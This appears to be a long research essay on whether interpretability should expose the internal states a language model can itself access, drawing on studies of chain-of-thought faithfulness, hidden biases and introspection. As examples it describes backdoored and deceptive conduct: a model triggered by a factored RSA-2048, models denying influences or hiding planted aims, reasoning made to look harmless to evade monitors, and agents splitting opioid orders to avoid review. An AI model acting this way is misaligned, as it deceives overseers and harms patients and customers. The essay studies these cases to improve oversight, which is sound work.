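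Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Explanations collected before training may therefore become inaccurate, and researchers may need to collect new ones as training proceeds. Belinda Li hopes that training a model to say it ignores users' suggestions will also make it ignore them. Gurnee and colleagues' training on reflections gives this idea some support, since it made models more honest in tasks that the training never rewarded. A separate verbaliser leaves the target model unchanged, which is safer when assessing a model that a hospital already uses.

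### Chain of thought as a partial report

A chain of thought differs from an explanation given afterwards because the model reads the text back and can use it to reach the answer. A model that writes down an intermediate sum and then adds to it has reported a step it used.

Other influences never need to appear in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the correct option came first in every example in the prompt, and models then tended to choose the first option. In other experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted about the answer, but mostly did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite research finding that explanations tend to be more faithful when the task requires reasoning. This may be because a long calculation usually has to be worked out in the text, whereas a hint can shift the answer within a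 single pass through the layers.

A chain of thought is therefore a better guide to how a model worked through a hard diagnosis than to whether the patient's race affected the diagnosis. Training can also make it less reliable, because a model penalised for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Belinda Li cites OpenAI research which suggested that larger models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. That was encouraging, but the research covered earlier models, and developers would have to repeat the measurement for each new one.

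### Three reasons for the same denial

When the medical model whose choice of painkiller depends on a patient's race denies having considered it, the denial could have three different causes:

| Cause | What happens when people ask in other ways | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| **No access:** the processes that produce reports can't read the state | The answers are no better than guesses | Reading the state from outside |
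| **Access without an accurate report:** the information is available, but the model answers with a typical explanation | Some wordings get accurate answers | Better questions, or training on accurate reports |
| **Access with a false report:** training has taught the model to deny it | The model reveals it where the habit of denial doesn't apply | Indirect questions, and evidence that doesn't rely on its word |

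Changing the state and repeating the doctor's question won't always distinguish these. A model that has learned to deny considering race will deny it whatever the state is, just as a model without access would. Researchers then need another way to elicit the information. The Taboo models' hints, for example, showed that they had access to the word they refused to say.

A successful probe doesn't establish that a model has access to the information either. Rubin and colleagues don't claim that the early version of OLMo used the information their probe found. Some of Lindsey's results are better evidence that a model can have access to a state without reporting it accurately. Several older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better.

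According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have trained models to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy. But such training requires known objectives, and success on these doesn't show that a model would disclose an objective nobody knew about. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to suggest hypotheses and decide what to investigate first, then testing the claims by other means. If a model reports that a feature caused its answer, for instance, removing that feature should change the answer.

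They also warn that a self-report can't establish that something is absent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a version of the injection experiments in which the model learns that half the trials will contain an injected thought. Suppose the model detects 20 per cent of injections, as Opus 4.1 roughly did, and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other trials. A report then raises the probability that a thought was injected from 50 to about 95 per cent, while the absence of a report lowers it only to about 45 per cent.

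## The case for and against self-access as the standard

Models' reports about themselves are unreliable, but Claude models seem to have a fairly small set of states that they can put into words, reason with and reuse. This suggests that an overseer might need to see only those states. The following argument for that view is a reconstruction that combines Christiano's idea that an overseer should know whatever the model knows with the finding that much of Claude's step-by-step reasoning depends on the J-space.

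1. An overseer needs the information on which the system can act.
2. Flexible, deliberate misconduct has to draw on states to which the system has access.
3. These states form a limited set that an overseer can identify.
4. Exposing these states is therefore enough.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows at most that exposing accessible states is enough to catch planned wrongdoing. An overseer also has to worry about honest mistakes and ingrained biases, which can occur without deliberation.

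### Why an overseer needs the system's information

Christiano has described an AI that is supposed to write original fiction but copies from an existing book. Suppose its overseer would give the copied story 8 if she believed it was original and 0 if she knew it was copied, and would give the AI's own best story 5. She can't search every book, so she gives the copied story 8, and training rewards copying. If she knew what the AI knows, she would give it 0, and training would reward the AI's own story.

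This is a good reason to think the overseer needs the AI's information, but she may need more. If a medical model never learned that two drugs interact, it has no internal state that represents the danger. She needs to know about the interaction, and having the same access as the model wouldn't help her.

She may also need to know what the system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. One example from discussions of Christiano's work is a model that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Before then, the model may have no state that represents its future misconduct, and it would be odd to say that it knows it will turn on its developers. Nobody can test the model by showing it the factors, because nobody can factor the number. Christiano suggests searching for such triggers using descriptions of a situation, such as "a world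 in which someone has factored RSA-2048", in place of the situation itself.

### Whether misconduct has to use accessible states

A model that sets out to deceive someone has to work out what she believes, choose what to tell her and adapt when she asks something unexpected. In Claude, such flexible reasoning seems to depend heavily on the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two examples that involve choosing and planning. In one, the researchers told the model that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and it had to decide whether to choose A again. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the readout, and swapping them reversed the decision. In the other, the model was completing a rhyming couplet. When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", the word before it also changed, from "coming" to "morning".

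However, Christiano has pointed out that a model's behaviour may depend on an estimate of some quantity without the model having any introspective knowledge of this. He was discussing definitions of knowledge, but the point also applies to misconduct. Suppose a sales model estimates how easily each customer gives in to pressure, and the estimate directly sets how insistent its messages are. The model treats customers differently and may harm them, even though it can't report the estimate or use it for anything else.

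A defender could reply that this behaviour is automatic, and that the premise covers only deliberate misconduct. Whether the reply works depends on how we distinguish automatic from deliberate behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define automatic processing in a language model operationally, as processing that is independent of the J-space. This definition may be useful for classifying tasks, but it would make the premise true by definition. Any misconduct that bypassed the J-space would count as automatic, so no experiment could refute the claim that deliberate misconduct goes through it.

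Testing the premise requires an independent sign of deliberation, such as the ability to get round an obstacle that never came up in training. Researchers could block the sales model's usual way of applying pressure and measure how often it finds another, with and without its accessible states. If it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with those states and 10 per cent without them, the result would support the premise. If it still succeeded in 70 per cent without them, the result would suggest that its flexible misconduct mostly didn't depend on those states. Existing results on two-step questions and summaries are only indirect evidence of how such an experiment would turn out.

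### Whether the accessible states form a limited set

How many states the self-access standard covers depends first on what "accessible" means. If a state counts as accessible whenever a later layer reads it, the standard covers almost as many states as the causal-use standard does. If the model must also be able to report the state and control it on request, the standard covers far fewer, but it leaves out the sales model's estimate.

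Settling on one sense still leaves choices about measurement. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions the lens favours. Suppose we push a middle-layer state a small distance along a direction $v$ of length one. The response of the averaged Jacobian $J$ is the product of three quantities:

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

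Here $a$ is the average size of the push's effect on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and $\rho_c$ is high if it stays the same from one text to another.

Suppose the effect always has size 1. If it points the same way everywhere, the lens responds with strength 1. If it reverses with every new token, or is reversed in half of all texts, the effects cancel and the response is 0, even though the model uses the direction just as much. The readout could therefore miss a state that made a model more candid in half its conversations and less candid in the other half. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on a small transformer and an idealised predictor, and remain neutral on whether the lens finds a global workspace.

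They also prove that the directions the lens favours can account for any share of the variance in a model's activations. For example, if a state has two coordinates and only the first affects later layers, the lens favours the first coordinate whether it accounts for 1 per cent of the variance or 99 per cent. So although the J-space accounts for a small share of the variance in Claude, researchers would have to measure its share again in every new model.

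Other versions of the lens would give the overseer different lists. Ostrow and colleagues define a family of lenses that pick up effects varying at different rates from token to token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes building the lens only from the pairs of token positions with the strongest connections. It also proposes leaving out each token's effect on its own position, to try to keep only the sparse concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants, such as freezing attention patterns or using a different number of texts, and their general findings held, which is some reassurance that the J-space doesn't depend on one exact formula. But an overseer has to act on particular words in a readout, and these could still differ between versions.

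The lens also can't list concepts that have no token of their own, although many of the model's computations may be able to use those concepts.

Training can also change which states are accessible. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes work by Atkinson and colleagues on models that report how much different features matter to their decisions. Fine-tuning moved the features to earlier layers, where the models' existing mechanisms for verbal reporting could use them. Training might also shift reasoning into a form the lens doesn't detect, especially if developers keep rejecting models with suspicious readouts.

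### Three claims of different strength

Someone who doubts that exposing accessible states is enough can still defend a weaker role for self-access. There are three separate claims:

- **Sufficiency:** interpretability has done its job once it exposes every state to which the system has access.
- **Minimum:** the overseer should have at least the access that the system itself has.
- **Priority:** researchers should look at accessible states before they look at others.

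If the reconstructed argument works, it supports the claim that revealing the states a model can itself access is sufficient. The claim that these states are the minimum needs only the argument's first premise, that an overseer must have the information on which the system can act. This claim also allows her to ask for much more. The claim that these states should come first is about the best use of limited time, so it could be good advice even if they were neither enough nor always necessary. Four hard cases help to separate the three claims.

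### A loan model that relies on ethnicity

A bank's model might estimate an applicant's ethnicity from her name and postcode, and that estimate might directly affect the decision. If nothing else in the model can use the estimate, the model can't report it, but a regulator would still want to know about it.

Real models are influenced by similar factors that they don't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them. A language model suggests factors that might affect decisions after seeing only a few sample applications. The method then produces two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite, and counts how often the decision changes. A factor counts as a hidden bias if its effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where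 the decision changes.

In one comparison, an added sentence gave the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In the rest, it gave financial reasons for its opposite decisions, even though the finances were the same. In a hiring task, four of the seven models tested were 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose candidates whose names suggested they were Black.

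A third of the detected biases are uncertain because their 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. The method also measures what models leave out of their written reasoning, and they might have been able to report an omitted factor if asked. An older paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 largely failed to detect the biases in the paper's results. That is weak evidence about self-access, because recognising bias in a set of results is a different task from reporting the state behind a decision.

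The loan model is imaginary, but it still shows that revealing the states a model can access isn't enough, because a complete account of what this one can report and reason with would omit the cause of the discrimination. Those states could still be the minimum that interpretability should reveal, since a minimum doesn't have to cover everything. But the example counts against giving them priority in every investigation. The regulator could change names and postcodes in a few thousand applications and compare the decisions without looking inside the model.

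### A model that keeps a secret

Suppose instead that the bank's model has information that a fund it recommends is about to close. It has been trained not to tell customers, but it uses the information to decide how quickly to sell. Self-access works best as a standard in cases like this, where the model reasons with information that it leaves out of its answers. The readouts that contained "reward" and "bias" in a model with a planted aim suggest that an overseer can sometimes find such information without the model's cooperation.

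As with the Taboo models, "accessible" has to include information the model was trained not to report. Timing is also a problem, as it is for Chalmers's log of thoughts. A list of active states might leave out the fund while the model answers a question about bank charges, but a list of everything the model could recall would include almost every fact it has stored.

It makes more sense to define the minimum by questions. If the model can find the answer to a question when the answer serves its own purposes, the overseer should be able to get that answer too. She doesn't have to ask every such question, but she needs a method that works whether or not the model is honest. If the privileged access hypothesis that Barez and colleagues describe is true of even a few important facts, studying behaviour alone won't meet the minimum.

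The case also gives an overseer who suspects that a model is hiding a plan good reason to look first at the states the model uses to plan. However, the AuditBench experiments suggest that internal tools may not find the plan sooner than well-chosen prompts would.

### A chess program without language

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It has no language, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught some of its ideas to grandmasters, as they report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

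When AlphaZero searches for a move, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let $z_t^+$ be its activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ its activations at the same step of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

and chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, so that it would involve few activations. (For ideas about preventing something, they reversed the inequality.) Such a direction may represent the idea behind AlphaZero's preference.

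They then tested whether each idea could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the idea, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the ideas. Another test compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest as not clearly new. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 ideas would remain.

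Four leading grandmasters each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which gives the last column:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
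| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The players' comments are further evidence that they understood something specific. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where the opponent would be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained how the pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's position. The same player had found none of AlphaZero's four plans based on this idea before the lesson, and two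 of four afterwards.

If self-access requires verbal report, AlphaZero has no accessible states, and the standard would expose nothing in it. The standard gives a more sensible result if a state counts as accessible when more than one computation can use it. The part of AlphaZero that proposes moves and the part that evaluates positions both draw on the layer where the researchers found many of these directions, so the ideas may be accessible in this broader sense.

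But showing the grandmasters the directions would not have taught them anything. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes designating an internal state from interpreting it. Researchers can designate a state by locating it, measuring it and showing what happens when they change it, even if they can't say what it represents in human concepts. Schut and colleagues had already designated AlphaZero's ideas, but the grandmasters still needed well-chosen examples to learn them. The case is therefore evidence that revealing the states a model can access is not enough, even when the list of those states is complete.

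It also shows how hard the minimum can be to meet. Schut and colleagues could discard ideas that their student program failed to learn, but an overseer can't assume that those ideas are harmless. The 97.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, since some candidates probably fitted only a single position. Still, for some systems a human overseer may be able to meet the minimum only with another AI's help, and she would then need grounds to trust that AI.

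### Knowledge divided among several agents

A hospital uses three AI agents to order supplies, and a pharmacist has to review any order of more than 100 units of a certain opioid. Each agent orders 90 units, so 270 arrive without a review.

Three AI agents might each place an order of 90 and so avoid a review that a single order for the total would trigger. If one agent planned this and instructed the others, that agent can access the plan, and an overseer with the same access will find it. But each agent may instead have learned from its own rewards that orders below 100 go through quickly. Then no agent needs to represent the total or the fact that the three orders together avoid the review, and an overseer with every agent's full access could still find only three ordinary orders of 90.

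If we treat the whole group as the relevant system, the figure of 270 is available to it in the sense that its members could work it out by sharing their information. But they never do, just as the two-bit system never compares its bits. If everything a group could work out counts as accessible, the overseer again faces an almost unlimited list.

Matching the agents' self-access is not sufficient here either, because the danger lies in the combined orders, which no agent has added up. Self-access still works as a minimum standard if one overseer has the access of all three agents, including the messages between them. Separate overseers, each matching one agent's access perfectly, could not add up the orders. Even a single overseer would have to think of adding them, so the hospital should also check total deliveries against its rules. It would be a mistake to prioritize the agents' accessible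 states, because the delivery records answer the question immediately.

### The minimum compared with the knowledge standard

Sufficiency fails in three of the four cases, and priority is good advice mainly when the overseer suspects a hidden plan. The minimum holds in all four if it includes information that training has taught the model to withhold, requires that the overseer can understand what is revealed, and covers cooperating agents together. With these conditions, it closely resembles the demand that an overseer should know whatever the model knows, but the two differ on some of the tests for a standard.

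The self-access standard and ARC's definition of knowledge by use each cover some states that the other leaves out. Christiano made his remark about introspective knowledge to explain why ARC's definition was "incomparable" with another that a commenter had proposed. If past lenders discriminated, an estimate of ethnicity would have helped the loan model predict their decisions in training, so the estimate could count as knowledge under ARC's definition. The self-access standard would exclude it because the model can't report it. A model may also have access to a plan, a goal or a mistaken belief, none of which is knowledge about the world. An overseer who learned everything the bank's model knew about the fund might still not learn that the model intended to keep customers uninformed.

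The knowledge standard gives an overseer less to read if the minimum means a running list of states. With about 25 lens vectors active at each position, a readout of a 2,000-token medical record would contain around 50,000 entries for a single layer, many of them repeated. An overseer with a reliable reporter could instead ask one question about the patient. Most of this advantage disappears if the minimum is defined by the questions an overseer can ask, but she then has to think of the right questions under either standard.

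Neither standard is fully precise. Christiano concedes that ARC's idea of knowledge isn't well defined, and the minimum depends on what "access" means, which is disputed. But the minimum is easier to make precise for a particular system, because people can list the tasks that matter and agree to count a state as accessible if changing it changes performance on several of them. People who follow this rule should mostly agree on which states are accessible, although they may disagree about which tasks to list.

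The minimum is also easier to check. To test a reporter against the knowledge standard, researchers need cases where they know the truth and an ordinary observer would get it wrong. For the minimum, they can change an accessible state while keeping the input fixed. If the system's choice changes, the reporter's answer about that state should change too. A reporter that only simulates what a human would conclude from the input would give the same answer both times, so the test would expose it. The same experiment could help with the knowledge standard, but it wouldn't show whether the state had tracked the truth.

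The test works only for states that researchers have already found and know how to change. A reporter could also pass every test with altered states and still miss something the model had worked out for itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* reports only moderate transfer between the attention heads that matter for reporting signals researchers have introduced and those that matter for reporting signals that arise in the model on their own.
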